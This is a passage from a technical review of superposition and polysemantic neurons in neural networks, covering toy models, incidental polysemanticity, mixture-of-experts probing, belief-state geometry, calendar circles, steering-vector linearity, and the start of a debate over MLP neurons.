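| Features per dimension | A known property with a known direction | Toy networks | The amount of superposition when the features are unknown |
| Effective features | An autoencoder latent, weighted by its use | Toy networks, image classifiers and Pythia-70M | The true number of features |
| Effective interference | An autoencoder latent | One layer of Pythia-160M | Whether interference harms predictions |
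| Helpfulness of virtual weights | A token, position or transcoder latent | A transformer with one layer | How many features the model stores |
| Response exponent γ | A candidate direction | Six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters | Whether features outnumber dimensions |

None of these measures gives a reliable figure for a whole language model. Only the entropy measure produces a count for a layer of a language model, and that count depends on the dictionary. Adding the counts across layers would introduce another error, because a feature can stay in the residual stream through many layers and would be counted repeatedly.

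Comparing the number of effective features in two versions of a model is more reliable than estimating the total for one. If researchers use the same type of autoencoder, dictionary size and text for both versions, a large difference probably reflects a difference between the models. They would still need to check that the autoencoders reconstruct both models' activations equally well, since poor reconstruction can lower the count.

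## Mixing that arises without a shortage of dimensions

A neuron can respond to several unrelated properties even when its layer has enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. The rotation of "French" and "legal text" described earlier is one example. Researchers have also proposed other causes. Mixing may arise by accident during training, it may arise because it makes combinations of properties easier to read, or training may produce disorganised solutions. It is therefore unclear how much of the mixing in language models comes from a shortage of dimensions, and whether superposition replaces the other kinds of mixing.

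### Two meanings of displacement

"Displacement" could mean that polysemantic neurons exist because features outnumber dimensions, so no other explanation is needed. To support this claim, researchers would have to trace the polysemantic neurons in a trained model to their causes and find that a shortage of dimensions accounts for nearly all of them.

It could also mean that learning to predict broad text removes other kinds of mixing from the network. Supporting this would require showing that those kinds of mixing decline during training, or that they are less common in models trained on broader text than in those trained on narrower text.

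Whether training removes accidental mixing and whether a shortage of dimensions explains a language model's polysemantic neurons are separate questions. If the model never had much accidental mixing, a shortage of dimensions could explain those neurons even though training had removed none. If training removed half of a large amount, the other half would still need an explanation.

Shi and colleagues found that toy models show both mixing caused by a shortage of dimensions and mixing without one. They also found that nobody had measured what proportion of the mixing in a trained model is of each kind.

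Such a measurement would first need a reliable count of polysemantic neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that this count can be wrong when several apparent concepts share a word. For example, a neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be detecting the word instead of two concepts. The paper proposes a measure of how much shared word forms contribute to the apparent mixing.

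### Incidental polysemanticity

Features can come to share a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to accidental overlaps in the random initial weights. Training then strengthens these overlaps. They found that both regularisation and noise can produce this effect.

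A preliminary report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how regularisation can cause this mixing. The network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but has no biases and at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ d). Each training input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1, which the network is trained to reproduce. A penalty of strength λ on the absolute values of the activations favours representing each feature with few neurons.

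Without the penalty, the network reproduces every input perfectly if each feature direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets these conditions. Two features can also share a neuron, with weights of +1 and −1, because the output ReLU removes the negative interference.

Leaving out constant factors, training changes the direction of feature i at the rate

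(1 − |wᵢ|²) wᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ) wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

The first term lengthens the direction and makes large weights grow faster than small ones. The second reduces positive interference. The third comes from the penalty and shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate. If we ignore interference, weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. For example, if λ is 0.01 and |wᵢ|² is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. As weights disappear, the threshold rises until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

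Two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, there is no interference to separate them. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore

(d(d − 1)/2) × (1/(2m)) ≈ d²/(4m)

The researchers tested this with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons approximately followed the formula. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. Widening the layer is therefore an inefficient remedy, because collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, about 65,000 here.

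#### How it relates to superposition

Two features that share a neuron in this way meet both conditions for superposition. Their directions overlap, and a ReLU recovers both values because the features are never active together. Unlike in the earlier toy models, a shortage of neurons did not cause the sharing, since the network had more than it needed. In the narrowest network, about 128 features share neurons, which is 0.5 features per dimension. A reliable count of more than one feature per dimension in a language model would show that the layer had too few dimensions for its features, but not that the shortage caused every case of sharing.

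If a layer has more features than neurons, its polysemantic neurons are by definition not incidental, because the features could not each have had their own neuron. But the same process that produces incidental polysemanticity could still be at work, with the initial weights determining which features share a neuron.

#### Whether it would happen in a language model

The training data in this experiment never has two features active at once, which helps shared neurons persist. In a comment on the post, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together and training lasted long enough. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect should be measured. The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension supports the reply for very rare features, since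 sharing causes almost no error and training therefore does little to separate them.

A bigger gap is that language models are not usually trained with a penalty on their activations. The researchers suggest that nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales activations, might also concentrate a feature in one neuron, but they did not test this.

Noise can affect polysemanticity and superposition in opposite ways. Bereska and colleagues list redundant storage under noise as a cause of polysemantic neurons, because a feature stored across several neurons has to share them with other features. But in their experiments, dropout consistently reduced the number of effective features. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of superposition.

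### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists say that neurons have "mixed selectivity" when they respond to combinations of task variables. The proposed benefit is that these combinations become easier to classify.

Suppose an animal has to respond when exactly one of two things, a and b, is present. If one neuron represents a and another b, the four cases form the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two cases that require a response from the two that don't. A third neuron that is active only when both are present moves one corner out of the plane. The linear readout a + b − 2ab, where ab is the third neuron's value, then gives the right answer in all four cases.

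Shi and colleagues describe two studies of the benefits and drawbacks of mixing. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showed that nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions that neural activity spans across the conditions of a task. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the estimated number of dimensions reached the maximum after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling. It did not reach the maximum in a simulated population that had the same noise but whose neurons each responded to only one variable.

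Orhan and Ma (2015) modeled neurons that average their responses to two stimuli, and found that this mixing makes each stimulus harder to recover from noisy activity. In their numerical comparisons, mixing reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' responsiveness did.

A small example shows why. Let two neurons have the values

r₁ = 0.75a + 0.25b, r₂ = 0.25a + 0.75b

with independent noise of equal size added to each. The readout 1.5r₁ − 0.5r₂ is correct for a on average, but the variance of its noise is 2.5 times that of a neuron dedicated to a. A rotation avoids this cost because it keeps the two directions at right angles, which requires a negative weight. Orhan and Ma allowed only nonnegative weights, and they considered only unbiased or linear estimators, so their result doesn't carry over directly to networks that suppress interference with a ReLU.

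Mixed selectivity therefore solves a different problem from superposition. It spreads activity over more dimensions so that a linear readout can use combinations of features, whereas superposition fits more features into a fixed number of dimensions. A language model could have both. For example, a neuron might respond to legal texts, and more strongly to French ones, because later layers use the combination. Someone who tested its responses to legal and French text separately would count it as polysemantic.

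### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce disorganised networks. The paper calls a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate ways of counting bricks and apples. It calls a representation entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other, such as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background.

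Researchers compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour. By running a network on every pixel, the researchers could display each neuron's activity as an image and see what that neuron contributed.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. To make the second, the researchers kept the first network's architecture, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same, but the networks produce them differently:

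- In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its output layer.
- Changing some single weights in the evolved network alters a recognisable part of the skull, such as the height of its mouth. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that have no clear meaning.

A shortage of neurons can't explain the difference, because the evolved network produces the same picture with the same architecture. A rotation is also unlikely to explain it, because the trained network still appeared disorganised when the researchers looked at the activity along other axes and changed the weights in random directions. They found the same pattern with two other pictures and with networks that used only ReLUs.

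The cause of the disorder is less clear. Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in its algorithm, its gradually growing networks and its lack of a fixed goal. When researchers had earlier used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce chosen pictures without users guiding the search, the resulting networks were larger than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the fixed goal matters more than the algorithm. The skull is also one of the pictures that people selected from a huge number of shapeless ones, and their choices may have favoured networks whose variations make sense to them.

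#### What is conjectured for language models

The evidence from language models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. In three trials each, GPT-3 always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but always gave a wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues argue that it might still have separate mechanisms, since the trained skull network has them and still produces the right output. This makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone, because correct answers don't count against it. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internals, including one of an Othello network that used many narrow rules for particular board positions.

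They suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fracture and entanglement. This reverses the first meaning of displacement, because disorganised learning would explain superposition. The toy models count against this as a general explanation, because they develop superposition when they only have to store sparse features in a narrow layer. Fracture could still add to the shortage of dimensions, because storing several versions of one concept gives a model more to represent.

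They are undecided about the second meaning of displacement. Training on many skulls instead of one might lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it, or to produce more fragments with a lower loss. They proposed this experiment but did not run it.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) comes close to testing this in language models by examining whether a model encodes a fact separately for different tasks, such as answering a multiple-choice question and verifying a statement. The study trained masks that target a fact's encoding for one task and measured how much performance changed elsewhere. For facts about which language a country speaks, the average entanglement scores were between 0.15 and 0.18 in three sets of results. Fracture should produce low scores, because masking a single shared encoding would affect every task that uses the fact. But the scores don't identify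 which neurons or feature directions encode the fact, so they can't show whether fracture causes polysemantic neurons.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

The proposed causes imply different results when researchers change a network and retrain it. In the table, the width predictions for the first two causes come from toy models. The other entries are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

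| Cause of mixing | Wider layer | New random seed | Neurons split, same number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of dimensions | Sharing can end once every useful feature has a dimension | Similar amount of sharing | Less sharing and better performance |
| Incidental collisions | Sharing continues well beyond that width | Different features share | Less sharing, little change in performance |
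| Mixed selectivity | Useful combinations remain | The same combinations return | Performance may fall if a split separates inputs that belong together |
| Fracture and entanglement | No clear reason for improvement | Different fragments, similar disorder | No clear prediction |

Widening the layer is the best way to distinguish the first two causes, but only if the layer becomes wide enough. Once it has a neuron for every feature, doubling the width should halve the number of incidentally polysemantic neurons and cut their share of all neurons to a quarter. Below that width, a language model might use the new neurons for features it had dropped, so sharing could continue through many increases in width. Nobody knows how many useful features there are, so if the mixing persists after widening, a shortage of dimensions could still be the cause.

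Retraining with a new random seed is most informative about mixed selectivity, because combinations that the task requires should reappear in every run. Changing the regularisation tests more directly for incidental collisions, because it should affect them strongly while largely preserving the sharing forced by a shortage of dimensions.

#### Splitting neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, increased the number of neurons in a network without increasing the number of nonzero weights. They split each neuron into several smaller ones, divided its inputs among them, and removed the smallest weights to keep the total the same. They then trained the original network for as long as the split one, so extra training can't explain the differences between the two.

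In one test, a network with eight neurons had to detect whether all four inputs were active in at least one of eight groups. Its accuracy was 78.7%. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

A random split separates features because two groups still collide only if all eight of their inputs end up in the same half. The researchers calculate that this reduces the expected number of collisions by a factor of about 128. But a random split can also break up a group. If each neuron's inputs are divided into random halves, a given group has only about a 57% chance of staying whole in at least one of the eight neurons, which may be why random splits helped less.

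The gains were generally larger when there were more groups per neuron, as expected if a shortage causes the mixing. Incidental sharing barely lowers accuracy, so undoing it should not raise accuracy this much. Kong and colleagues also improved several image classifiers in this way, but left transformers to future work. The experiment supports a shortage as the cause in small networks designed with too few neurons, but it does not show how much of the mixing in language models comes from a shortage and how much is incidental.

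### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. "Toy Models of Superposition" predicted that this would reduce superposition. In an ordinary layer, a neuron reserved for a rare feature uses computation on every token. If unused neurons require no computation, a network can give rare features their own neurons with less computation.

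Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction, but two studies have examined it. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) split the toy model into experts without changing the total number of parameters. With 100 features, they compared a single network of width 20 with 4 experts of width 5, 10 of width 2 and 20 of width 1. The number of features stored per dimension fell as they added experts.

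The single network's reconstruction loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues calculated features per dimension from the lengths of the feature directions, without checking whether a decoder could recover the values. Their result agrees with the prediction about superposition, but part of the reduction may come from storing fewer features.

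Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used probes limited to a few neurons to detect 58 properties, including parts of speech and types of code, in 12 trained language models. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe on a single neuron often detected a property almost perfectly, while probes on ordinary models usually needed several neurons. The advantage was greater in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, also did better than the ordinary OLMo model with seven billion, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the difference.

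However, the comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted them. They also reported the best expert for each property, which gives a model with many experts more chances to contain a good neuron. A neuron that detects one property well can also respond to others, as the neurons for compound words did in the earlier probing experiments.

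Herbst and colleagues attribute the difference to reduced superposition, but their probes don't measure overlap between feature directions or count the features in a layer. An expert that receives a narrower range of text has fewer features to represent, which would reduce both accidental collisions and sharing caused by a shortage of dimensions. The experiment therefore shows that architecture affects how easily single neurons can be interpreted, but not which kind of mixing has declined.

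## Overlap that follows the structure of text

In the toy models with independent features, two features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, whether or not their meanings are related. Overlap in language models is often more orderly. Related features tend to point in similar directions, and representations of the days of the week form a circle. This overlap may come from a shortage of dimensions, but it may also reflect relations in the text that help the model predict the next token.

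### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two ways for a network to represent one thing with several neurons. The note uses an example by Thorpe from 1989, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes there are 16 kinds of object, and a network could represent them in at least three ways:

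| Code | Neurons needed | Neurons on for one object |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | 1 |
| One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | 2 |
| A different on-off pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | 0 to 4 |

The second code uses composition. A red circle and a red square share the neuron for red, so their vectors overlap (cosine similarity 1/2), but the directions for "red", "circle" and "square" are at right angles. The third code uses superposition and needs the fewest neurons, but the pattern for a red circle may not resemble the pattern for a red square, and a later neuron generally can't pick out all red objects with a weighted sum.

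Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same patterns. If n features can occur in every combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, and m neurons have only 2ᵐ, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, each can have its own pattern. Twenty neurons can hold 20 features that combine freely, or about a million that never combine. Sparse features fall in between. Most of their combinations are rare, so a network can use some of those patterns for other features. A code can also mix the strategies. For example, it can represent each object by combining one colour with one shape, while the colours overlap with one another and so do the shapes.

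### Correlated features that help one another

In text, features often occur together because they are related. To study how this affects superposition, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on known features whose correlations came from real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appeared in them and a 0 for each that did not.

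Interference between features can help when the features occur together. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network stores both along one dimension with a weight of 0.71. When both have the value 1, the stored value h is 1.41, and each word's reading is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1. Half of each reading is interference from the other word, so the readings would be wrong without it. If one word does appear alone, both readings are 0.5, which is too low for the present word and too high for the absent one. A negative bias and a ReLU can reduce the error for the absent word.

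The general result concerns a network without a ReLU. If the feature values vary along at most m independent directions, the best such network rebuilds them perfectly, and the interference in the reading of feature i, measured from the averages, is

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

The interference is proportional to the feature's own value, so it adds exactly what the feature's short direction vector leaves out. In real text this is only approximately true, and the remaining variation still causes errors.

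This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each stored feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. When the network relies on correlations instead, the squared lengths add up to m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with ReLU filtering and 200 with correlations. Weight decay therefore favours using the correlations, and so does a narrow layer.

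#### When clusters and circles appear

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it placed them in opposite pairs, as in the models with independent features. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

Similarly, the word network's directions formed clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories at a width of 200. The clusters weakened as the width rose to 800, but weight decay restored them. In a network of width 1,000, the 12 months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears near February and December more often than near August. No two months had directions at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

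Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months appeared in one passage, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled. Words related to the Beatles depended on context even more. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 in real passages, but barely reconstructed them when each was the only word in the input. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages that contained "Beatles".

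At a lenient recovery threshold of 0.5, 522 words were recoverable from a network of width 800 with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 only with a nonlinear one, for a total of about 5.7 words per dimension. The 522 were the most frequent words, and there were fewer of them than dimensions. In this network, helpful interference therefore didn't replace the kind of superposition that needs a nonlinearity. Both could affect the same word. For example, related words raised the reading of "Beatles", while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in passages where only the related words appeared.

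The experiment has the same limits as the original toy model, and a bag of words leaves out word order. Prieto and colleagues also have no complete theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.

### Beliefs about hidden causes

A different theory starts from the information a next-token predictor needs. Suppose a source repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. If a predictor has seen only "01", the next digit must be the random one. If it has seen only "10", either the 0 was random and the next digit is the fixed 0, or the 1 was random and the next digit is the fixed 1. After either context, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the contexts differ in what comes later, because the digit after next is certain to be 0 only after "01".

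The three places in the cycle are hidden states, because the predictor sees only the digits. A belief state is a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. If η is the list of these probabilities and the next token is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing x. The division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

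Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such sources. One source had three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about its current state form a fractal in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs and found the fractal in a two-dimensional plane. The fit worked on the 80% of inputs they had held out. It failed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the map wasn't flexible enough to produce the fractal from any data.

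With another source, different beliefs often led to the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the model's internal representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found these beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers.

A proof shows that a recurrent network, which passes a single state from token to token, must keep all this information to predict as well as possible. The argument is less direct for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. Optimal prediction also doesn't require the beliefs to be linear, since a hand-built transformer solves the second task without a linear belief geometry. The evidence that trained models represent beliefs linearly therefore comes from experiments. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the models use these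 beliefs.

#### Ten dimensions instead of 242

A text has many hidden causes at once, such as its language, its subject and the mood of its author. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied five independent processes running in parallel. Each token encoded one output from every process as a single number between 0 and 431, and the model received only that number, not the separate outputs.

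A belief about one three-state process consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two of them determine the third. Together, five such processes have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. A general belief about the combination needs

3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

If the processes are independent given the tokens, the probability of a combination is the product of five separate probabilities. Tracking each process separately is then enough, and it takes only

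5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

Three of the processes in the experiment had three hidden states. The other two were of a more general type, but their beliefs also had three coordinates and varied in two dimensions.

In a transformer of width 120, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the residual stream after training, while the joint representation would have needed 135. Models of width 480 gave similar results, although they had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint representation. The main plane for each process was nearly at right angles to the others.

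The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This meant the processes were no longer independent given the tokens, so tracking them separately lost information. At every noise level, the models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, the representations later expanded into more dimensions and the models predicted better. The early compression had made their predictions worse, even though they had dimensions to spare.

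#### How this differs from a packed list of features

The models in this experiment used about ten dimensions, even at a width of 480. If they stored each state of each process as a separate feature, a layer that wide should have let them give every feature its own dimension. That would take 15 dimensions if all five processes had three states.

The 15 entries fit into ten dimensions because of how probabilities work. For one process, the three directions can be 120° apart in a plane, which is the same triangle that appeared in the toy models. If the belief is (b₁, b₂, b₃), a linear readout recovers every probability exactly:

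bᵢ = 1/3 + (2/3)(wᵢ · h)

The triangle in the toy models needed a ReLU to recover the features, and recovery failed when several features were active together. In this triangle, the three values can be recovered for every belief because they always add up to 1. It meets both conditions for superposition, overlap and recoverability, but it doesn't represent more independent quantities than it has dimensions.

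Shai and colleagues take this to refute the assumption that a model with enough dimensions would put all concepts at right angles. The assumption does fail for states of the same process, whose directions overlap because their probabilities depend on one another. But it held up well across processes, since the models gave each process its own plane. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a feature is one state or a whole process.

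The two theories also differ on why contexts have similar vectors. If a layer packs unrelated features, the overlap between their directions has no meaning. In a belief geometry, contexts have similar vectors when they lead to similar predictions about the rest of the text.

### Circles and curves

The belief experiments used artificial sources, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied trained language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they looked for features that need more than one dimension. They define a feature as a function from some inputs to one or more numbers. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be reducible, because a model could treat them as two separate numbers.

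"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and examined each group separately. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th for irreducibility, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. All three formed circles in calendar order, and Mistral 7B had similar circles for weekdays and months.

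To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then changed the activation at the word "Monday" as follows:

1. Train a linear probe that maps the activation to a point on a circle, with one position for each day.
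2. Move the point to the position of another day.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that it no longer identifies the day.

In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. When the researchers tried points all over the plane in Mistral 7B, the angle largely determined which day the model named. The circle also had sensible positions between the days, such as the vector for "very late on Monday", which lay closer to Tuesday.

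This is much better evidence than a picture of a circle, because a model can evidently have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

#### Could a circle be a set of compressed features?

A circle in a language model could also be a set of correlated one-dimensional features represented in too few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months in a network that did no calendar arithmetic and had a separate feature for each month. The circle came from words that appear in the same passages, and in the artificial example it disappeared once the network had enough dimensions.

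To distinguish the two cases, they separate features that indicate whether something is present from features that give a value, such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained a network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations between cities to exploit, yet the network arranged 1,000 cities as a map. Compression of correlated features therefore can't explain the map. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when they kept only the two map coordinates in the representation, and to 22.4% when they removed only those coordinates.

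By this standard, the weekday circle in Mistral 7B looks like a value, because the model's answer changes with the angle. But correlations between the days might have created the circle before the model learned to calculate with it. The bag-of-words result doesn't rule this out, because it depends on months that appear in the same passage, whereas a language model reading "January" is processing only one month at that position. One test would be to train the same language model at several widths. If the circle is due to compression, the months should move towards right angles as the layer widens, but if the model needs the circle for arithmetic, it should remain.

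#### A curve that counts characters

In text with limited line length, a model has to predict where the next line break comes. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variation. The count therefore wasn't represented by a single direction, as might be inferred from a linear probe that could predict it with an R² of 0.985. In a dictionary of ten million latents, ten represented the count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two were active at once.

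Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. Changing the count represented in them was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Attention heads rotate the curve. In the residual stream, the directions for the current count and for the line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head transforms them so that a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, which lets the head detect that the end of the line is near.

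The curve is a compromise between using a single direction, which would need very long vectors at one end to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and using 150 directions at right angles, which would take up too much of the layer. The researchers reproduced the shape by starting with vectors that were similar only to their neighbours and projecting them into five dimensions. Counts a little further apart then had negative overlaps, and those further still had positive ones again. They found the same alternating pattern in Claude.

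Gurnee and colleagues describe the ripples in two ways. In the first, ten separate features are squeezed into six dimensions, and the ripples are interference. In the second, the model represents one number on a curve, and the ripples result from keeping many values distinguishable in little space. Both descriptions involve a limit on dimensions, but the feature count is ten in the first and one in the second. The exact shape may also vary. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later fitted a fixed helix to a base model's activations for counts from 20 to 300 and reported an R² of only 0.18.

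### A test of linearity with steering vectors

Circles and curves still lie in small linear subspaces. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the more basic assumption that features are directions. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations, and they have used the success of this method as evidence for the assumption. Those who make it usually also expect a stronger feature to correspond to a longer vector in the same direction, and the sum of two feature vectors to represent both features.

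Hewitt found counterexamples to both by training steering vectors with gradient descent. In the first experiment, a single vector steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

These results contradict the idea that a vector which steers towards a task is the direction of a feature for that task. They don't show that activations on normal text are anything other than sums of feature directions, because even a model with perfectly linear features could behave this way. Suppose A, B and C are perpendicular feature directions, and the model performs a task when that feature's reading is above 0.6. Take the vectors

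v₁ = A − B + 0.5C, v₂ = B − A + 0.5C

The first triggers only task A and the second only task B. Their sum is C, which triggers only task C.

The four strengths have a similar explanation. Suppose that four tasks receive the scores s, 2s − 1, 3s − 3 and 4s − 6 when a vector has strength s, and that the model performs the task with the highest score. The first task wins at s = 0.5, the second at 1.5, the third at 2.5 and the fourth at 3.5. Each score is a linear reading of the activation plus a constant, and only the choice between them is nonlinear. The vectors in the experiments may work differently, but the examples show that the behaviour alone isn't enough to answer the question.

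Hewitt argues that vectors trained for this purpose are no less natural than the usual alternatives, such as differences between average activations or the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and asks anyone who objects to define "natural". Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but says researchers shouldn't rely on any given direction being linear.

Other work supports the narrower conclusion about steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that perturbations at right angles to a steering vector can work almost equally well, so behaviour doesn't single out one direction. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The latents for the intended concept were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time.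 The low rate may partly reflect flaws in the autoencoder's dictionary. If steering vectors are poor guides to feature directions, both their success and their odd behaviour are weaker evidence about whether features are linear than researchers had assumed.

### Whether structure competes with superposition

A particular overlap between features may come from the structure of the text or from a shortage of dimensions, and making the layer wider helps to tell which. In the bag-of-words network, the directions for the months moved towards right angles when the layer had more dimensions, so their overlap came from compression, although correlations in the text determined its form. The belief geometry stayed the same in models with hundreds of spare dimensions, so a shortage can't have caused it.

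A layer can also store structured features in superposition. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of many sparse features, each with its own small subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly at right angles. A layer can hold far more of these features than it has dimensions. A circular feature would occupy a plane instead of a line, but would be packed the same way. In a layer of width 4,096, ten active circular features in random planes, each contributing a vector of length 1, would disturb a reading along any other direction by about 0.05, the same as the ten one-dimensional features in the earlier example.

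Whether such packing is worthwhile again depends on sparsity. The circle for weekdays is a good candidate because most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays. The character count is a poor candidate because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, its six dimensions are in use on almost every token, so sharing them with other features would cause constant interference. The five artificial processes were also active at every token, and the models represented them in separate planes.

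Natural language probably has too many hidden causes for a model to represent each in its own perpendicular subspace. Shai and colleagues expect the full space of beliefs about natural text to exceed the width of any residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. Factoring greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed, but a layer of width 4,096 still has room for only 2,048 three-state processes in perpendicular planes. If a model tracks more than that, some of the planes must overlap, and the rarely relevant ones could do so with the least harm to predictions. The experiments with five processes don't test this, because even the smallest models had far more than the ten dimensions those processes needed.

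## The dispute over whether MLP neurons are in superposition

A language model could pack many features into its residual stream and still dedicate each MLP neuron to a single feature. Neurons are a natural place for features because each has its own nonlinearity. But for several years, many interpretability researchers thought neurons mixed features too much to be studied directly, and turned to sparse autoencoders. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that this was largely a mistake.

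The dispute began when Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued against a specific version of the superposition hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In that version, a network that runs out of neurons stops grouping related things and puts unrelated things together only because they don't interfere. Many arrangements would then be almost equally good, so researchers would learn almost nothing from knowing which things share a neuron. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

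### The car circuit

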